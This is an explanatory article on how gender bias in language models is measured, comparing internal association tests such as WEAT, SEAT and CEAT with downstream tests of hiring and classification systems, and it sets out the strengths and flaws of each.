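# Measuring Gender Bias in Language Models Through Downstream Tasks: Reasons and Limits

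## What is gender bias in a language model, and where can it be measured?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict words, either the next word in a sentence or a missing one. Because people wrote the text, the model picks up their habits of speaking about women and men along with grammar and vocabulary. Developers then build on the model to translate, answer questions, rate the tone of reviews or sort job applications. Gender bias is a general term for the ways gender affects such a system when it should not.

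Definitions of gender bias vary in scope. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) defined it as "preference or prejudice toward one gender over the other". In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) defined social bias as differences in treatment or outcome between groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. A system that scores women above equally qualified men is plainly biased under the 2019 definition, but calling it biased under the later one requires an argument that the difference arises from such imbalances. This matters in practice because several recent hiring tests found such systems.

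Most of the research also treats gender as binary, as Stańczak (2023) found in reviewing 304 papers for *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*. This is partly for convenience. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in an online biography, and acknowledged that this erases people who fit neither category. Most of the tests share this limitation.

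### From a body of text to a ranked list of applicants

Suppose a hospital wants software to rank applications for nursing posts, and the language model in that software links "nurse" with "she". The software may or may not rank a male applicant lower because of that link. To find out, a researcher can take measurements at several points between the raw text and the final ranking.

The text comes first. Developers gather a corpus, a collection that runs from hundreds of millions to trillions of words and word pieces. A researcher can count how often "nurse" and "she" occur near each other and compare that with chance. Stańczak uses a standard formula for this, pointwise mutual information:

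PMI(she, nurse) = log ( p(she, nurse) / ( p(she) × p(nurse) ) )

So far, the score describes only the text. A score of zero means the two words appear together no more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and a high score means they appear together much more often.

Pre-training is the model's first training, on this large body of general text. The model predicts a word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output). This is repeated an enormous number of times. During pre-training, the model develops an embedding for each word or sentence, which is a list of numbers. In BERT, a much-studied model from 2018, the list has 768 entries. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how closely the model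 relates the two words.

At this stage a researcher can measure bias in two ways. One is to check whether the embedding of "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", which is the idea behind the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The other is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to competing words. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) uses questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. It takes the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men", scales them to add up to one, and uses the difference as the score. Suppose the hospital's model completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" at a probability of 0.6 and "he" at 0.2. Scaling turns these into 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 0.5. If the two words were equally probable, the score would be zero. Both methods yield an *intrinsic measure*, which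 is a bias score that comes from a model's internal vectors or word probabilities, without an applied task.

The hospital's developers have to set up a pre-trained model before it can rank applicants. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for one task, such as old applications labelled with who got the job. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can add a bias of its own, since the old decisions may have been unfair. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and feed its embeddings to a separate, smaller classifier. Or they can prompt it, which means putting instructions or examples in its input ("score this applicant from 1 to 10") without changing the weights. Each method produces a system that performs a task, and a researcher can test how that system behaves. A bias score from such a test is a *downstream measure*, which much of the literature calls an extrinsic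 measure.

Bias in a model's output can be measured in the probabilities it assigns or in its top answers, and the results can differ. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested "decision models", language models that return a probability for each option so that other software can act on the top one. Given children's phrases with no clue to the writer's gender, the model clef-flash put an average probability of 0.59 on "girl" rather than "boy". Yet when it named one of the two as its top answer, it named a girl 89% of the time. A small but consistent lean becomes a large one when software keeps only the top answer. Likewise, if a model always scores a male nurse slightly below an equally good woman, he will always come second.

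After the software ranks the applicants, a recruiter at the hospital may read the whole list or only the top five names. Gallegos and colleagues note that a system's bias depends partly on whether there is such a human intermediary. A score for the software's ranking therefore doesn't by itself show who gets hired.

Researchers define "intrinsic" bias differently. Some, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, call bias intrinsic when it is in the pre-trained model and extrinsic when it appears after fine-tuning; others use "intrinsic" only for bias in the embeddings. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) note in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* that outsiders often cannot access the embeddings and probabilities of large modern models. Their method therefore prompts a model for word associations and treats the answers as a proxy for its internals.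 The distinction between intrinsic and downstream bias is even less clear for a general-purpose chatbot.

"Probe" also has more than one meaning. In Stańczak's strict sense, a researcher probes a model by training a separate classifier on its embeddings to predict some property, such as grammatical gender. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings contain that information. In looser use, a probe is any test of what a model has learned, including fill-in-the-blank sentences. Havinga uses the word for questions put to a finished model, such as how acceptable it is to harm a man or a woman to prevent a catastrophe.

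### Three things that go by the name of bias

The link between "nurse" and "she" is a *stereotyped association*. It isn't necessarily inaccurate, since most nurses are women. Sun and colleagues describe an early finding that the more closely an occupation's embedding was tied to female words, the larger the share of women in that occupation in the United States. Such an association is a property of the model, and its effect on an applicant depends on how the model is used.

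*Unequal treatment of otherwise identical inputs* concerns what the system does. Researchers usually test for it with a counterfactual swap, in which they submit the same application twice, change only the name or the gender words, and compare the results. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, attached twelve pairs of male and female names, and had five models score the candidates for the role of nurse, doctor, secretary or finance manager. Candidates with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale.

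Female names had the advantage in all four roles, and the advantage was smallest for the nurse (0.17 standard deviations of the score differences, compared with 0.26 for the secretary). Stereotypes alone would have given women their largest advantage as nurses and a disadvantage as doctors. A link between "nurse" and "she" could explain the male nurse's slight disadvantage, but not the male doctor's. Hoffstedde and colleagues did not measure the models' internal associations, so their study does not directly test how those associations relate to the scores, but it does show that the stereotype alone is a poor predictor of these results.

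Models' choices still partly follow gender stereotypes, though. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and swapped the names between the two CVs. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. They favoured women in every profession (though not by a statistically reliable margin for carpenters), and the preference tended to be stronger in jobs with a larger share of women, with a correlation of 0.48. The models seem to favour women in general, and more so in jobs stereotyped as female. When they rated each CV on its own, the difference almost disappeared, so a hospital that scores applicants one by one could get different results from the same model than one that compares them in pairs.

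A screening tool could pass a test of overall balance by choosing women and men equally often, yet still sort them by stereotype, for example by steering men away from nursing. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked six mid-sized open models from 2024 to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for 332,044 real job advertisements from India. The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across models. Part of that range had little to do with gender, because reversing the order of the two candidates raised one model's share from 1.4% to 99.9%. The researchers then adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women exactly half the time. Even then, between 21% and 38% of the women would have had to change occupation to match how the men were distributed.

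Which gender is favoured also varies with the model and the type of output. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, was the only one of thirteen models to favour men in résumé screening, and ten of the other twelve favoured women. Salary estimates favoured men in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), in which five models each played two kinds of recruiter and read 2,484 résumés in female and male versions with the same work history, education and skills. The male version received the higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and recruiter, by 1% to 2.8%, while the lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men.

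However, their versions also differed in adjectives, with words such as "empathetic" in the women's and "decisive" in the men's. When the adjectives were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. How much unequal treatment a study finds therefore depends on what its designers counted as "otherwise identical".

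*Unequal error rates* are different because measuring them requires a right answer. A system that names a person's occupation from a biography is either right or wrong, whereas nobody can say what score an applicant deserves. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers on 397,340 biographies across 28 occupations, after removing the sentence that stated the occupation. For each occupation, they compared the percentages of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. The difference between those two rates is a group gap. Their simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier got right, so a recruiter who relied on it would have started from an even more male pool. Men had the lower rate in occupations with few men, such as nursing.

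These 2019 classifiers were far simpler than current models, but researchers still measure bias in a similar way. Arzaghi and colleagues test models such as Llama-3.1 on credit and employment data using equalized odds, a related measure that compares the rates of both correct and mistaken positive decisions across groups.

Measuring the gap between groups and swapping gender words can give different results for the same system. De-Arteaga and colleagues also swapped the gender words in the biographies, and between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles. Swapping those words could no longer change any predictions, yet sizeable gaps remained in some occupations because the biographies of women and men in the same job differed in other ways. One classifier also gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations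 where it showed little or no gap, so a system can use information about gender without making more mistakes about one group.

Average accuracy can also hide a gap between genders. Sun and colleagues imagine a system that links "secretary" correctly to women 60% of the time and to men 20%, with the rates reversed for "doctor". Its overall accuracy is the same for both genders, even though it is biased in both occupations.

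### Two kinds of harm

If the hospital's software moves the male nurse down the list and he misses an interview, he suffers an *allocational harm*, which occurs when a system distributes jobs, loans or other opportunities unfairly. If a model makes every nurse in its stories a woman, it causes a *representational harm* by portraying a group narrowly, even though nobody loses a job. Sun and colleagues trace the distinction to a 2017 talk by the researcher Kate Crawford.

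Researchers disagree about how closely representational and allocational bias are connected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) makes the more careful claim that representational harms often contribute to allocational ones and can also do damage on their own. The more careful claim fits the hiring results better, because a model that rates male doctors lower is hardly acting on the stereotype that doctors are men.

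Arzaghi and colleagues link intrinsic bias to representational harm and extrinsic bias to allocational harm, but this is only a rule of thumb, because downstream tasks such as translation can also cause representational harm. In an example from 2017 that Sun and colleagues cite, a system translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and then back into English as "She is a nurse. He is a doctor."

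Researchers have not agreed on how to classify unequal error rates. Sun and colleagues put them under allocation, and Gallegos and colleagues under representation. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* gives them a separate category, "capability fairness", and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* has a similar one, "quality of service".

Havinga addresses this confusion by stating in advance which behaviours count as bias, what harm each does and to whom. In yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and visas, five of the six models gave women a higher probability of the favourable answer than men, by at most 1.5 percentage points. Havinga classes this as an allocational harm to men only if an application acts on the answer.

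## How do tests of a model's internal associations work, and how far can they be trusted?

A researcher can measure how strongly a model associates "nurse" with "she" before anyone builds a hiring tool on it. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) as arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they pair up concepts. People respond faster when two concepts seem alike, so someone who pairs male names with "salary" faster than with "wedding" shows an association between men and careers. Embeddings have no response times, so Caliskan and colleagues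 measured how close the words' embeddings are to each other.

### How WEAT turns four lists of words into a score

The test needs two lists of *target words*, for example "engineer" and "mechanic" in one and "nurse" and "librarian" in the other. It also needs two lists of *attribute words*, for example male words ("he", "man") and female words ("she", "woman"). It checks whether "engineer" and "mechanic" lie closer to the male words than "nurse" and "librarian" do.

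The calculation starts with the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. Dividing by it removes the effect of length, so only direction counts. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles, and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

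Each occupation then gets an association score. If A is the list of male words and B the list of female words, the score of a word w is:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the word lies closer to the male words. Suppose "engineer" scores 0.20 and "mechanic" 0.10, while "nurse" scores −0.30 and "librarian" −0.10. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target list and subtracts one total from the other:

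S = (0.20 + 0.10) − (−0.30 − 0.10) = 0.70

A difference like this could arise by chance, so the researcher runs a permutation test, which regroups the four occupations into two pairs in every possible way and counts how often the statistic is at least 0.70. Only the original grouping out of the six reaches 0.70, so the p-value is one in six, or about 0.17. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 or 0.01, which is impossible with four words. Caliskan and colleagues' gender tests use eight words in each target list, which gives 12,870 groupings and allows much smaller p-values.

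The figure that most papers report is the effect size:

d = (average s in the first list − average s in the second list) / standard deviation of s over all target words

In the example, the averages are 0.15 and −0.20, so the difference of means is 0.35. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the four scores spread, is about 0.222. This calculation divides by n − 1 rather than n, as Caliskan and colleagues did, according to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size of about 1.58. By psychologists' rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is large.

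Halving every score reduces the difference of means to 0.175, but it also halves the standard deviation, so the effect size is still 1.58. The effect size measures the difference between the two lists' means relative to the spread of the scores, so it can be large even when the differences are small. Two models can therefore have the same effect size even though one links occupations to gender half as strongly as the other.

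Subtracting 0.30 from every score also leaves the effect size at 1.58, even though all four occupations now lean female ("engineer" scores −0.10, "mechanic" −0.20, "nurse" −0.60 and "librarian" −0.40). WEAT compares two lists with each other, so it can't detect a lean that both share. Rozado found such a lean in hiring decisions, where models favoured women in every profession.

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe, a set of embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text. Male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The effect size was 1.06 for mathematics against the arts and 1.24 for science against the arts. People who took the career and family version of the Implicit Association Test had an effect size of 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the human and GloVe effect sizes have different meanings, because the "subjects"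 of WEAT are words. The gap therefore doesn't show that GloVe is more than twice as biased as people.

They also scored 50 occupation names individually, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in American labour statistics for 2015.

### Adapting the test to models that read sentences

GloVe gives every word one fixed embedding. BERT and later models give a word a different embedding in every sentence, so "nurse" has one embedding in "the nurse arrived" and another in "to nurse a grudge". Researchers must therefore choose sentences to put the words in before they can run WEAT on such a model.

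In the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), May and colleagues applied the WEAT formulas to embeddings of whole sentences, one per sentence. They used deliberately bland sentences, such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there". *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) describes a variant by Tan and Celis that uses the same kind of template but takes only the embedding of the word of interest, because the rest of the sentence can make the comparison less clear.

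Bland templates cover very few of the contexts in which people use a word, and the context can change the result. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, gave BERT sentences with a missing word. It completed "Men excel in ___" with "science" and "Women excel in ___" with "sports", but it chose "wit" for both the man and the woman who were "known for" something. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) therefore uses real sentences from Reddit comments. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws one sentence per word and computes a WEAT effect size. It then combines the rounds into a weighted average:

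combined effect size = sum of (vᵢ × dᵢ) / sum of vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size in round i, and the weight vᵢ is larger when that effect size is less uncertain. The spread of the 10,000 results also shows how much the bias varies with context.

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used the model's word probabilities instead of distances. BERT is trained to fill in missing words, so they had it fill in "___ is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he". A high probability could mean that BERT prefers "he" at the start of any sentence. To correct for this, they blanked out the occupation too ("___ is a ___") and recorded the probability of "he" again. The association is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and the bias score is the difference between the associations for "he" and "she".

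The correction can change the score considerably. Suppose the hospital's model completes "___ is a nurse" with "she" at a probability of 0.6 and "he" at 0.2, but with the occupation hidden it gives "she" 0.2 and "he" 0.4. The word "nurse" has tripled the probability of "she" and halved that of "he", so the score in favour of "she" is log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.79 in natural logarithms. Without the correction, it would be log 3, or about 1.10.

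Two large benchmarks replaced templates with sentences that crowdworkers wrote. StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), covers gender, profession, race and religion. In one kind of item, a sentence has a gap and three possible words to fill it: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that makes no sense. The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical word than to the contradicting one, and the ideal is 50%. A model that chose at random would also score 50%, so the benchmark includes the nonsense word, which a competent model should rank last.

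CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. A pair might read "She was too emotional to lead the team" and "He was too emotional to lead the team". This is a counterfactual swap, but the score comes from word probabilities and not from a task. The method hides the shared words one at a time and adds up the log probabilities the model gives them. It leaves out the probability of "she" or "he" so that the model's general preference for one pronoun doesn't decide the result. As with StereoSet, the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence.

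### What internal tests do well

All these tests take little work to run. Caliskan and colleagues downloaded embeddings that others had trained and needed only a few short word lists. They didn't have to collect and label job applications or train a classifier. Developers can also run the tests on a general-purpose model before anyone knows what it will be used for.

Association tests are also useful for studying language itself. Researchers have used WEAT to compare gender associations across many languages, and between adults' and children's language. WEAT scores describe associations rather than decisions, which is not a drawback for this purpose.

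Internal measures can also help to show how much of an association came from the training text and how much the model added. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst computed how strongly Wikipedia's text tied each word to gender, and compared that with the embeddings that word2vec, a method from 2013, had learned from the same text. On their scale, where negative numbers are female, "nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the embeddings. The average strength of the association for stereotyped words rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while 200 randomly chosen neutral words barely changed on average. They attribute the increase to indirect links, since two words that share many neighbours can end up close together in the embeddings even if they seldom occur side by side. The hospital's model could therefore link "nurse" to "she" more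 strongly than its training text did.

One practical limit is access to the embeddings, the lack of which already kept Guo and Caliskan from testing GPT-3 systematically in 2020.

The role of WEAT has also changed since 2016, when Caliskan and colleagues set out to show that embeddings reproduce the results of a psychological test. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes how researchers later began using WEAT to predict bias. A predictor has to meet a higher standard, and much of the criticism concerns whether WEAT's score is stable enough.

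### The score depends on the words and on how common they are

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can measure bias in a word that has none. If a word occurs equally often, relative to chance, with "male" and with "female", its dot products with those two words are equal in an idealised word2vec model. But WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings, and embedding length tends to vary with word frequency. For example, if both dot products are 6, the neutral word has length 3, and the two gender words have lengths 4 and 5, then the cosines are 6/12 = 0.5 and 6/15 = 0.4. The neutral word gets an association score of 0.1 only because one gender word is more common than the other.

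This flaw probably has a limited effect on gender tests because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, pairs such as "man" and "woman" occur about equally often in most collections of text. They expect more trouble with vaguer lists, such as lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

They also showed that changing the attribute words can easily reverse a result. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the largest possible effect size and a p-value of zero.

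The demonstration is more extreme than normal practice, however. With only one target word on each side, the effect size is always at its maximum in one direction or the other, however small the difference between the words. The p-value is just as uninformative, because there are only two ways to arrange two words, so this version of the test can only return 0 or 0.5. Lists of eight words are much harder to manipulate, but researchers still have to choose the words, and their choice affects the score.

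Husse and Spitz showed this with realistic word lists when they repeated Kurita and colleagues' experiments on BERT. For the career and family test, the original study had cut the two lists of gender words to three each (such as "he", "men" and "boys") and reported a significant effect of 1.12. Husse and Spitz kept those six words, changed the career and family words to adjectives where possible, and dropped the career and family words they could not change. The effect fell to 0.54 and was no longer significant. With the full lists it was 1.00. BERT also gave some very rare words probabilities so close to zero that the computer could not calculate a score.

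Word lists are even harder to transfer between languages. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) notes that in languages with grammatical gender, nouns of the same gender have more similar embeddings than their meanings would suggest, even when they name inanimate objects. The embedding of an occupation may therefore be close to that of "she" partly because the noun is grammatically feminine. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) concludes that methods developed for English don't work well in such languages. Most research on gender bias still concerns English.

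### Erratic results on sentence models

May and colleagues applied SEAT to seven models from 2018 and earlier, and the newer models looked less biased than the older ones. They advised against trusting this result, arguing that WEAT and SEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence, because a test that finds no bias may have used the wrong words or sentences.

Some results also made little sense. The tests of mathematics against the arts and science against the arts examine nearly the same stereotype with lists of the same size, so their p-values should be similar. They were similar for a simple model that averages GloVe embeddings. But for BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, and for GPT, an early OpenAI model, it was 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. By the usual standard, BERT was biased about mathematics but not science, and GPT was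 biased about science but not mathematics. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may be less neutral than they look, or that the cosine may be a poor measure of similarity in these models.

They found even stranger results for a model called ELMo, but those results have not held up. Husse and Spitz found that a bug in the original code had retrieved ELMo's embeddings of characters instead of words. Fixing it changed the career and family score from −0.38, the reverse of the stereotype, to 1.38. Tan and Celis had built on the same code, and their score went from −0.10 to 1.41. The bug doesn't explain the odd results for BERT and GPT.

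Husse and Spitz also ran several tests on the same five models, the newest of them from 2022. These are their scores for the association of men with careers and women with families:

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT (whole sentence) | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| SEAT variant (word only) | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| CEAT (Reddit sentences) | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

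The tests give similar results for ELMo, which scores high on all three, and for BLOOM, which shows almost no bias. They give conflicting results for OPT, whose bias is very large in bland templates but small in Reddit comments, and for BERT. The two versions of SEAT differ only in whether the embedding covers the whole sentence or the single word, but across eight tests of different kinds of bias, BERT's scores on them had a correlation of −0.44. Biases that looked strong in one version tended to look weak in the other.

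Statistical significance doesn't settle such disagreements. CEAT pools 10,000 rounds, so it can detect tiny effects, and even GPT-2's score of 0.03 was significant. SEAT has the opposite problem, because a nonsignificant result doesn't establish that bias is absent. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that SEAT found no significant bias in four of six test sets for a debiased version of BERT, and concludes that the test is ineffective for BERT. The debiasing may also have worked, but SEAT's results can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

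Kurita and colleagues proposed their probability score as the remedy. On BERT, it found significant bias in five categories where WEAT found none. But they also replaced lists of names with common words such as "he" and "she", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Husse and Spitz made a more controlled comparison and found the reverse: cosine tests produced more significant results than probabilities did, and were more stable.

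Kurita and colleagues also found that BERT associated 80% of a list of positive character traits, and 78.9% of a list of negative ones, more strongly with "he" than with "she". This looks more like a general lean towards "he" that remained after the correction for the pronoun's overall probability than a stereotype, which would link some traits to men and others to women.

After Husse and Spitz corrected the errors, the published results agreed better than before. For gender, they recommend embeddings of single words over those of whole sentences, and words such as "woman" and "man" over first names, which also carry information about age and ethnicity.

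### Flaws in the paired sentences

Crowdworkers' sentences are more varied than templates and therefore harder to check. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two benchmarks for coreference resolution. They found that the benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure. Some pairs express no recognisable stereotype, and some differ in more than the group in question or contain grammar and spelling errors. In others, the two groups or descriptions don't form a sensible contrast.

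Given the invented pair "My mother was pregnant" and "My father was pregnant", a model should assign a higher probability to the first, because it describes something common. If a benchmark counted this as a preference for a stereotype, it would penalise the model for being accurate. The score is a simple percentage, so a faulty pair counts as much as a good one. A developer who lowers a model's score from 60% to 50% can't know how much of the change came from reduced stereotyping without reading the pairs.

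Averaging can hide bias even when every pair is sound. A model that strongly preferred the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly rejected it in the other half would get 50%, the ideal score.

### Gender that remains after debiasing

If an internal score is a good measure of bias, a model with a score of zero should have little bias left. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this on two sets of word embeddings whose creators had reduced gender bias according to a common definition. Under that definition, a word's bias is its projection on the *gender direction*, the embedding of "he" minus the embedding of "she", so a word with a projection of zero counts as unbiased.

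To debias word embeddings, Bolukbasi and colleagues took finished word2vec embeddings and removed the gender direction from every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". Zhao and colleagues instead trained new GloVe embeddings so that most of the information about gender collected in the last number of each word's list of numbers. Users could then delete that number.

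Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original embeddings, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They clustered the debiased embeddings of those words into two groups by similarity, without using gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate in both experiments.

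| Accuracy in recovering gender | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi's method, grouping | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Zhao's method, grouping | 100% | 85.6% |
| Bolukbasi's method, classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Zhao's method, classifier | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Debiasing moved "nurse" away from "she", but "nurse" stayed close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had moved in the same way. Most words stayed the same distance from one another, so the old groups remained. Gonen and Goldberg argue that discrimination is more likely to come from these groups than from any link to "she". A program trained on biased hiring decisions could pick up on words typical of women's résumés even if the résumés contain no pronouns.

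They criticized the gender direction as a measure of bias, but WEAT performed fairly well in their study. When they ran it on the debiased embeddings with first names instead of words like "he" and "she", it still found significant links between men and careers and between women and families. So one internal measure can miss bias that another detects, particularly when the debiasing method directly targeted the first.

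### The case for repairing cosine measures

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, dispute that Gonen and Goldberg's results discredit cosine measures. They suggest that the debiasing may have been incomplete, since it removed only the gender information captured by a particular set of word pairs, or that the groups that remained may reflect something other than gender. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so the embeddings of "nurse" and "caregiver" should be close together even in a model with no notion of gender. An algorithm that separates care work from manual work will also separate most stereotypically female jobs from stereotypically male ones.

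This is a fair objection to calling everything that remains "gender bias". It does less to address the practical worry, because a hiring program could still disadvantage women by using the difference between care work and manual work, wherever that difference comes from.

Schröder and colleagues add to Ethayarajh's criticism of WEAT. They argue that it can also underestimate bias and that its scores are not comparable between embeddings. Their replacement, Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings (SAME), keeps some of WEAT's principles and reformulates the parts they consider faulty. It has separate versions for *stereotype*, where some occupations lean male and others female, and *skew*, where occupations on average lean toward one gender. The skew version would detect the shared female lean in the earlier example, which left the WEAT score at 1.58. To check SAME, they retrained BERT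 on deliberately biased text, so that they knew in advance which biases a good measure should find.

They want to repair internal measures instead of abandoning them mainly because measuring bias in a task is "always task specific". If the hospital fine-tunes a model on unfair hiring decisions and the resulting ranking is unfair, it can't tell from the ranking alone whether the bias came from the pre-trained model or from the decisions. A developer comparing several embedding models without a particular use in mind has the same difficulty, because each task could put the models in a different order. Cosine measures apply to any word or sentence embedding.

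Some software also uses the cosine directly. If the hospital ranked applications by how close their embeddings are to that of the job advertisement, a difference in cosine between a man's application and a woman's would directly produce a difference in rank. An internal measure then comes close to measuring the system's behaviour, provided it uses the same kind of text. The cosine is a weaker guide to behaviour when the embeddings feed a trained classifier, because the classifier can use any regularity in them, including the groups that Gonen and Goldberg recovered.

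## Why measure gender bias in a task, and how is it done?

The most direct way to find out what the hospital's software does with an applicant's gender is to run it and look at the results. Researchers also give more specific reasons for preferring downstream measures, but some of these hold only if the test resembles the way people use the system.

### What a task adds

The most influential reason for measuring gender bias in a task concerns harm. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Embeddings were the most common subject, with 54 papers. Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. About one paper in six argued that stereotypes could lead to lost opportunities, usually through résumé screening, and many of these never measured the effect.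 Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

Measuring bias in a task can make it easier to see who is harmed and how. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, compare a CV filter with WEAT, a test of associations between word embeddings. If the filter passes over good female candidates more often than good male ones, qualified women lose interviews. It is unclear who is harmed, or how, when WEAT finds that male names lie closer to career words. Even so, a third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures, which, like WEAT, test a model's internal representations rather than its behavior in a task.

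The argument works well for a CV filter, but a biased result on a task doesn't always show harm. Misreading a pronoun in an invented sentence about a nurse and a farmer doesn't itself harm anyone. The harm would have to come from a product that contains the program, such as a tool that summarises reference letters and credits a female surgeon's operations to a male colleague. A researcher has to argue for that link between the test and the harm, just as someone who studies embeddings does. Blodgett and colleagues also insist that representational harms matter in their own right, so a study of stereotypes doesn't need a hiring decision to justify it.

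When a task has a practical use, its errors harm identifiable people. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* gives the example of hate speech detection software, which censors people when it flags their harmless posts and leaves the targets of abuse exposed when it misses abusive ones.

A downstream test also covers everything that developers add after pre-training, such as old hiring decisions in the fine-tuning data or the cut-off that turns a score into a rejection. These later steps can matter a great deal. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested three programs for coreference resolution, the task of deciding which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Women made up 38.5% of managers in the United States, but only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female in a word list that such programs used. The three programs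 never linked "manager" to a female pronoun. As in Havinga's tests, bias can grow when a system has to choose one answer, and a measure of the data or the embeddings would miss that increase.

This advantage depends heavily on how closely the test matches real use. If a researcher tests the hospital's own software, with its own prompt and cut-off, the result applies to the hospital's applicants. Running the same language model on a public benchmark measures its bias on a different task, and the hospital's settings could make that bias larger or smaller.

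Downstream tests also don't require access to a model's internals. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that many fairness tests need only the person's group, the correct answer and the system's answer for each case. With two groups and yes-or-no answers, the test needs only the share of cases in each of the eight possible combinations. Outsiders can therefore test a commercial model whose embeddings are secret, whether or not the task is realistic. But they need to know people's gender and the correct answers, and few datasets include both.

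Hardt and colleagues also proved that such tests are limited, because systems with the same eight shares can work in very different ways. Suppose one hospital tool marks men down directly, while another gives credit for a training course that fewer men have taken. If both produce the same shares, every score a researcher computes from them will be the same, even though many people would judge the tools differently.

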